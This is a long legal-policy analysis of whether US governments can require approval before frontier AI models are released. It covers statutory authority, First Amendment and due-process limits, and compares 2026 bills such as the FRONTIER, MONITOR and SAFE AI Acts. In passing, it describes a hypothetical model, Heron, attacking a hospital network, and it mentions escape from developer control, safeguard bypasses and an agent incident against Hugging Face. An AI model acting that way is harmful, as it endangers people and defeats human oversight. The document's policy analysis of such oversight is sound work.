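A federal agency could refuse Heron's release only if Congress had given it that power, even if testers had watched Heron attack a hospital. No existing statute clearly lets an agency keep a model from the American public until the agency approves it. Congress could pass one that does, but the statute would also have to respect free speech and give developers a fair procedure. Courts usually consider first whether the agency had authority to act, because if it didn't, they need not decide whether the action was constitutional.

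### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. President Biden used it to collect reports on large training runs. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists it first among the existing powers the government might use to oversee AI.

Section 705 lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so officials could make Alder hand over Heron's test results. Critics of Biden's order objected that the act exists to promote production, not to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is part of any sophisticated manufacturing process. This answers the objection well, but only for reporting requirements.

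Title I of the act goes further by letting the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Bullock and colleagues describe how this might become a partial licensing system. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to prioritize other work over frontier models. They call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

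Title I is also a poor fit for a finished model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Mark and Scher think advanced chips might qualify but model weights would not, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Officials could perhaps limit the chips Alder uses to run Heron for its customers, but they could not use this power to stop Alder from publishing the weights.

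The act's remaining powers depend on consent. Title III lets the government offer subsidies and purchase contracts with conditions attached. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such agreements as a kind of voluntary pseudo-licensing, to set common safety standards or even to pause together. A developer that did not sign could ignore the standards.

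Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding measure. The measure became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October President Trump invoked the act to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Unless Congress extends the act again, the power to demand reports will lapse along with Title I.

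### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. Its wording is closer to a release ban, because it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions and license exceptions. But the Supreme Court set out two conditions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that tie the act to foreign affairs. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

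Selling access to Heron in Toronto would probably meet the condition about foreign interests, but selling it to a hospital in Ohio would not, unless the government relied on an indirect interest such as Alder's foreign shareholders. That argument would turn a sanctions law into a general power over any American company with foreign investors, and a court would probably reject it. The act is also poorly suited to addressing the risk that an American criminal might misuse the model.

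IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and the same exemption limits section 4817 of the export law. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer could argue that it also covers a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's essay calls IEEPA "even shakier" than export law as a basis for the June controls on Anthropic. It adds that an earlier emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, would not help much because it was meant for imports.

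Another emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, may let the president shut down or take over electronic devices, possibly including servers. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use it for AI. Even if the government did, the law would let it stop machines from running but would provide no process for reviewing a model.

### The major questions doctrine

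The major questions doctrine would make it hard for the government to win an argument that the general language of one of these laws covers AI releases. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it.

Three recent cases show how the Supreme Court applies the doctrine:

- *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022): a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let the workplace safety agency impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.
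- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022): a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the environmental agency push the country's power supply away from coal.
- *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023): a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion in debt.

In each case, the government's reading of the statute was possible, but it claimed a power of a new kind and size. AI licensing under the Defense Production Act would look very similar. The law is more than 70 years old, no president has used it to license a product's release, and private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Mark and Scher say there is "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply. Unclear wording wouldn't help the government much either, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous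 statutes.

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Court considered how the doctrine applies to an emergency law, IEEPA. It held, six to three, that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. That holding would not by itself defeat a ban on model releases under IEEPA, because it depends on the difference between regulating and taxing, and IEEPA expressly mentions prohibitions.

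The justices' disagreement about method matters more for AI. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary interpretation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, wanted an exception for foreign affairs.

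An administration that presented AI licensing as a defence against foreign hackers might therefore win three votes. Roberts also left it some room. He stressed that tariffs fall under Congress's core power to tax, and he did not settle how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs. But the six justices in the majority, whatever their method, would look for words in the statute about approving a product before its release. The Defense Production Act has no such words, and IEEPA's licences cover only dealings with a foreign interest.

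Most legal writers on the subject conclude that a general approval requirement needs a new statute. Bullock and colleagues' short answer to whether existing powers are enough is "no". Just Security's essay on the executive order predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* suggests that the president may not even be able to compel developers to join the existing voluntary review. This agreement is fairly persuasive, especially since Mark and Scher favour approval and so would benefit from finding an easier route. The conclusion applies less to an order against one company over a specific foreign danger, which the government can defend on narrower grounds.

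### Which parts of a model are speech

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law, but it cannot override the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

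Courts have rarely found a danger serious enough to justify blocking publication. In 1979 a federal judge did, and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

An approval requirement raises the same concern if releasing a model counts as speech. The leading cases on software come from disputes in the 1990s over export rules that required a licence to post encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish a program called Snuffle, and a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It found that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing rules lacked proper safeguards. Its ruling did not protect object code, the version of a program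 that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. But the court said judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

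Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect the weights. The weights resemble object code, since people don't read trillions of parameters to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts are purely functional.

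Mark and Scher also set out the opposing view, that this separation does not work for a language model. Unlike a lift shaft, the weights exist to produce language, so regulating them could be more like regulating a printing press than a building. Critics add that compulsory safety tests would lead developers to retrain their models, and that retraining can change answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

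Mark and Scher have the stronger position on the weights, but it would not help the government much with a hosted model. Alder's customers receive Heron's answers, not its weights, and the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce. The law here is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

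Free-speech protection is weakest where a model acts rather than informs. In 2000 an appeals court found that a trading program's buy and sell signals were not protected speech, because the seller told customers to follow them mechanically. By similar reasoning, an agent that breaks into a hospital network is acting rather than speaking, even though it works by producing text.

### What the government would have to prove

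If a court decided that an approval requirement restricted speech, the outcome would depend largely on what the agency tested. A rule that targets particular content must pass strict scrutiny. It must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires it to serve an important interest and leave people other ways to communicate.

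Mark and Scher expect an approval system to include some tests that mainly concern a model's actions, such as whether Heron can take over a computer, and others that concern the content of its answers, such as whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. The system's drafters should therefore prepare for strict scrutiny.

The government could probably show a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to Congress's judgement about national security. Both cases involved statutes, so a law that records the evidence of danger would be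 easier to defend than an executive decision.

### Freedman's safeguards for licensing

A valid reason for licensing speech is not enough without a fair procedure. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and required three safeguards:

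- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- A court must decide promptly, and any restraint before its decision must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.

Applied to AI, these rules would reverse the default in a simple approval system. Suppose Alder applies on 1 February to release Heron, and the agency has 30 days. The agency could not leave the application unanswered. By 3 March it would have to approve the model or ask a judge to block it. To block the release, the agency would have to prove that Heron was too dangerous, rather than Alder having to prove that it was safe.

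The timing would be difficult. The Court in *Freedman* pointed to a New York procedure that offered a trial within a day and a decision within two days after the trial ended. An investigation into why a model misbehaved can take weeks or months. A statute could let a judge extend the review for a stated reason, but courts might object if extensions became routine.

*Freedman* may not apply in full. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system for large events in parks did not need all these safeguards, though officials still needed clear standards and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court. An approval system that tested models only for hacking ability might qualify for this lighter treatment. But if a drafter relied on *Thomas* and a court did not agree that the tests ignore content, the whole statute could be struck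 down, so it would be safer to include the safeguards.

### Publishing open weights

Publishing weights raises a harder constitutional question than selling access to a hosted model because it looks more like traditional publication. The developer gives a work to anyone who wants it, often with source code and a research paper. An order blocking the entire release would cover material that *Bernstein* and *Junger* treat as speech. An order blocking only the weights would be easier to defend, because the developer could still publish its paper and training methods.

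The government's practical case for acting in advance is also stronger for open-weight models. With a hosted model, a court may ask why officials did not rely on filters, monitoring or a later shutdown, but none of these works on downloaded weights. Mark and Scher compare an open release to the training in *Holder*, because a dangerous group could use the model's help for its own purposes.

The closest precedent is probably a case about files for 3D-printed guns. In 2015 a federal court in Texas refused to block State Department restrictions on posting the files online, although it accepted for the purpose of the case that they were speech. Like model weights, the files give anyone who downloads them the means to make something dangerous. But a frontier model also has many harmless uses, so a ban on publishing its weights would prevent far more lawful activity than a ban on posting gun files.

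The government would also have to explain what a ban would achieve if similar weights were already available abroad. The *Progressive* case ended because the information had already been published elsewhere. If a Chinese model with the same hacking ability were free to download, blocking the release of Heron's weights would do little to protect hospitals. An agency would have a better case if Heron could do something that no publicly available model could.

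### Requests that a company dare not refuse

The government has so far influenced most releases through requests, which leave no licensing decision to challenge. But the First Amendment can also apply to informal pressure.

The classic case on informal government pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer later visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban books and the distributor was legally free to ignore it, but he stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court called this a system of informal censorship and struck it down, partly because it lacked the safeguards that a formal system would need.

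In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may persuade but not coerce. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Lower courts judge such claims by the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

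These factors give a mixed result for the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to chosen partners. The government had clear power over OpenAI, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models gave OpenAI good reason to see the request as a threat. But the known wording was that of a request, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with consequences.

OpenAI would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. Officials in *Bantam* and *Vullo* objected to a message, whereas the objection in June was to a model's hacking ability, so a court might see the request as ordinary safety policy. The case would be much stronger if officials had used access to favour one political party or demanded changes to a model's political answers. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that any approval system invites retaliation against disfavoured companies, especially when the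 product can create expressive content. The August ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon shows that this danger is real and that courts can act against it.

The main difficulty is finding someone able and willing to sue. A developer that expects to need official goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue the government over this one. Its customers could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a case about pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their posts to disappear. Developers also restrict models for their own reasons, so people who wanted to use GPT-5.6 would face a similar problem. Even a successful plaintiff may not get damages. When *Vullo* was sent back, an appeals court found the official immune because the law had not been clear enough at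 the time.

A statute could deal with informal pressure more reliably than lawsuits can. For example, it could require officials to put any request to delay a release in writing and report it to Congress.

### Notice, reasons and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. A company can invoke this only if it stands to lose something the law recognizes as liberty or property. If a statute provided that an agency "shall" approve any model meeting the standard, Alder would have a claim to approval once Heron met it. Alder's claim would be weaker if the statute provided only that the agency "may" approve. It would have a stronger claim if the agency withdrew an approval already granted, because Alder and its customers would have relied on it.

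Mark and Scher expect few due process problems, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the law gives officials vague discretion over approvals, they can more easily use it as leverage, and a developer has less to rely on in court.

Fair procedure normally requires notice of the problem, reasons for the decision and a chance to respond. The June shutdown provided little of this. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that developers may be less open about vulnerabilities if their cooperation leads to recalls.

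Companies have a harder time responding to a government decision when the evidence is secret. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company with Chinese owners challenged a presidential order to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but no right to see classified evidence.

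Under the same rule, Alder could demand the unclassified record of Heron's tests. But if the test were classified, as the National Security Agency's threshold is, that record might reveal little. A statute could let lawyers with security clearances see the classified records, require an unclassified summary, and have a judge review the full evidence in private. Alder's engineers would also need enough detail to fix the fault, which a summary written for lawyers might not give them.

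The agency would also need a fair procedure for making its rules. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final text can take up to 90 more. Together these steps could take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Open-weight models can catch up with the hacking ability of closed ones in that time, so a threshold could be out of date by the time it took effect.

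Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause" or for military and foreign affairs functions. Courts accepted a 2003 emergency rule on pilots' licences even though it came more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But judges interpret these exceptions narrowly, and an agency could hardly claim an emergency for every new model. Congress could instead set the main standard and create a faster process for updating the technical tests, though the agency would still have to explain each update.

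### Whether a state could require approval

A state can regulate safety within its borders without permission from Congress. California could in principle bar developers from offering a new frontier model to Californians until a state agency approved it. The First Amendment and due process would apply to that law as they would to a federal one. But the major questions doctrine, as the Supreme Court has developed it, concerns federal agencies, so California's courts would interpret the state agency's powers under state law.

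Federal law can override state law, which is known as preemption, in three main ways:

- Congress can say so in a statute.
- Federal regulation can be so complete that it leaves no room for the states.
- A state law can conflict with a federal one, because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

No federal statute does any of these things for AI model releases in general. The White House's March framework only recommended that Congress override state laws. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review, and Alder could take part in it while also applying to California. In December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force must rely on existing legal grounds.

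One such ground is the Constitution's implied limit on state laws that burden trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge on this basis to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold within its borders, even if producers elsewhere have to change their practices. Its case would be weaker if it tried to stop Alder from releasing Heron in another state, such as Texas.

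A California approval law could still delay a release across the country, because a developer might find it simpler to wait than to block Californians. But the law would do little about open weights, since Californians could download a model published elsewhere. State officials would also need their own testers, and might not have access to the NSA's classified tests.

The effect of a federal approval system on state law would depend on how Congress wrote the statute. Under federal law, only the federal government may regulate radiation safety at nuclear plants, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors for economic reasons. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. If an AI statute did not address whether federal approval protected developers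 from state rules and lawsuits, they could spend years in court finding out.

### What the statute would have to contain

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a federal power to block dangerous models days before the June letter, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser's article in War on the Rocks proposes a dedicated review agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by the industry. To make approval compulsory and give it a good chance of surviving in court, a statute would need:

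1. **A clear grant of power.** It should name the agency and say in plain words that a developer may not release a covered model without its approval.
2. **Definitions of "covered model" and "release".** These should state whether the rule applies to previews, major updates and internal deployment, and should treat open weights separately.
3. **Findings about the danger.** Congress should record the evidence that certain abilities threaten public safety and explain why lighter measures are not enough.
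4. **A standard that depends on what a model can do.** The agency should have to approve any model that meets the standard, and the law should forbid it to consider the political views in a model's answers.
5. **A short deadline that favours release.** If time runs out, the agency should have to approve the model or ask a court to block it.
6. **A burden of proof on the government.** A developer could have a duty to supply test results and access, but the agency should have to justify a refusal.
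7. **Notice, written reasons and a chance to fix the problem.** The developer should see the unclassified evidence, and lawyers with clearances should see the rest.
8. **Fast review by a named court.** The judge should be able to examine classified evidence and decide within days or weeks.
9. **A quick way to update the tests.** The agency should publish its reasons for each change, even if it has to keep some test questions secret.
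10. **Limits on emergency orders and informal requests.** An emergency order should expire unless a court extends it, and officials should put any request to delay a release in writing.
11. **A rule on state law.** Congress should say whether states may add their own approval requirements, and whether federal approval affects lawsuits over harm.
12. **Money and staff.** Without enough testers, the agency could not meet its deadlines, and it would have to approve models it had barely examined or go to court with weak evidence.

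## July to December 2026: the bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without approval but give the government power to stop a dangerous one. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by three House members, would put government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. None of the three is law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

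### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a larger draft by Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That draft included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June.

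On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The July bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years:

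- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the developer has reduced the risks enough.

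Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI in three years. An auditor would check whether Alder followed its own framework, but no verification organisation would have to judge whether its model, Heron, was safe enough. This is a weakness in the design, because a hospital's exposure to attack does not depend on Alder's revenue.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed lowering the computing threshold as algorithms improve. Under the July bill, if a dangerous model needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the department would have to ask Congress to change the law.

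### How private verifiers would judge a model

The verifier's standard in the bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Gary Marcus had suggested a similar test to the Senate in 2023.

This comparison is difficult for a general-purpose model. If Heron brought its users $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that cost $1 billion, the expected loss would be only $10 million. A verifier using those figures could accept very weak safeguards. It might decide differently if it gave extra weight to deaths or the worst possible outcomes. The bill does not prescribe a method. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence, and the department would decide whether they were adequate.

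A verifier that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

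These are sensible protections, but revocation works best when failures are frequent enough to expose careless verifiers. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years.

Under the bill, a developer can release a model without waiting for the verifier, which assesses the company continuously and has access to unredacted records. A developer can also publish a model's weights without anyone's consent, although the bill lists this as a change that may require a new risk assessment and a new public report.

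### The power to block in an emergency

The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

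The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

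Anthropic had almost none of these protections when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted its models in June. The bill would still leave the decision with the same official. Third Way argues that vetting has little value to the public if the outcome depends on a developer's relationship with the White House. The hearing and the court would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

The damage threshold for government action is high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and incidents would have to be reported within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control, but it is much less likely that officials could have shown beforehand that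 it threatened 50 people or $1 billion in property.

The bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards probably would not have met the threshold either. The July bill makes its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but it could still coexist with de facto licensing. Lutnick had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain Anthropic's models, and officials could call that a separate ground for another shutdown like the one in June. A White House request like the one to OpenAI might not count as a restriction.

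The bill is also unclear about whether a danger counts if it already exists elsewhere. It covers weapons help that is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that people can get from a rival's chatbot. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the source is something other than a foundation model. Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could produce the same result, might therefore not work under this bill.

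### What Trahan changed in November

Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed.

The second change reverses the July bill, which would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary of that bill named the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Over five months, the proposal changed from suspending state rules on model development to protecting the strictest ones.

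Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, and they call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals. Under the July text, the government could require a company to have a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a verifier would judge the company's overall protection. No federal rule would specify, for example, how hard it must be for a user to make Heron attack a hospital.

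### The MONITOR Act would require approval

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package on AI safety. According to the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would ensure oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Schiff had given his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress had failed to regulate social media and could not fail again. He praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

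The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. If officials did not make a decision, the model would stay off the market unless the law treated a missed deadline as approval.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI, for example, delayed the release of GPT-5.6 until officials agreed. But under the Act, a developer that released a model without consent would break the law, not just risk the administration's displeasure. The Act would also have outside bodies assess models, whereas OpenAI negotiated directly with officials in June.

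If the regulator routinely accepted the verifiers' reports, these private organisations would in effect decide which models reached the public, much as notified bodies do for some products in the European Union. The regulator could avoid this by repeating some of the tests, but it would then need its own skilled staff.

### The SAFE AI Act would put testers inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the day Trahan released her revision. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy argued that companies should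 show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies deployed them internally or publicly. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

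This is formally compulsory testing with a power to block, because the secretary has to act to stop a release, but in practice it could come close to an approval requirement. If Alder could not lawfully release Heron until the evaluators had finished, a slow evaluation would delay the release just as an unanswered application for approval would.

The tests before internal use address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but much would depend on when internal deployment begins. OpenAI's agents were taking a test during the incident, and a company could argue that a model being tested isn't yet deployed, because the test helps it decide whether to deploy the model. A rule that applied only after testing would miss the same kind of incident.

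The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are much broader than control over releases. To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

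Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If Heron broke into a hospital's computer systems while doing unrelated work for a customer, the hospital could seek damages from Alder. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when officials have not objected to a release, though no court could make Alder pay more than it owns.

The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. But the government would need some time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the European Union had to postpone its own rules when the standards were not ready.

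The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives the department only 180 days to issue its main rules. White House review and public comment can take longer than that, by Mark and Scher's figures.

Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes making CAISI a regulator. It argues that Congress should fund CAISI's technical work and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. Separating these roles might encourage companies to speak openly with testers who cannot punish them, but the officials making the decisions would understand the tests less well. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, several times its reported budget.

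### The three proposals compared

In the table, an asterisk marks a detail from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the November revision may have changed. A dash marks a detail that is not established, though the bill may specify it.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Approval requirement | Halt power, with duties to publish and undergo assessment | Compulsory tests and standards, with a power to block |
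| Status | Introduced on 3 December | July bill in committee; revised version released on 19 November | Discussion draft |
| Models covered | Advanced models; threshold – | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger developers* | Frontier models; threshold – |
| What triggers review | Planned release | Continuous assessment; an emergency order needs an imminent risk* | Internal or public deployment |
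| Assessor | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers* | Government evaluators |
| Standard | – | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk;* no binding federal safety standards | Set by the government |
| Time limits | – | Orders last 45 days, then 90 days, renewable* | – |
| If the regulator is silent | The developer waits, unless a deadline provides otherwise | Release goes ahead* | Tests come first; the secretary must act to block |
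| Appeal | – | Fast hearing, then federal court* | Sponsors promise due process; route – |
| Penalties | – | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order* | Civil penalties and liability for harm to others; amounts – |
| State law | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain |
| Start date | – | Main rules due after 180 days; company frameworks after a year* | Emergency power almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

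### Other bills, from a kill switch to a ban

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Most do not concern the release of frontier models, and those that do range from monitoring to prohibition.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

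The bill is hard to apply to open weights. If the duty covered every copy of Heron, Alder could never lawfully publish the weights, so the bill would in effect ban open release of the most powerful systems even though it requires no approval. If the duty covered only the copies on Alder's own servers, the switch would not affect copies held elsewhere.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for developers above a computing threshold. Nextgov's headline called this a "federal approval framework". But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a duty to submit a model for testing, which a developer can meet without a favourable result. On that description, the bill makes test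 access compulsory and places an absolute bar only on companies that refuse to take part.

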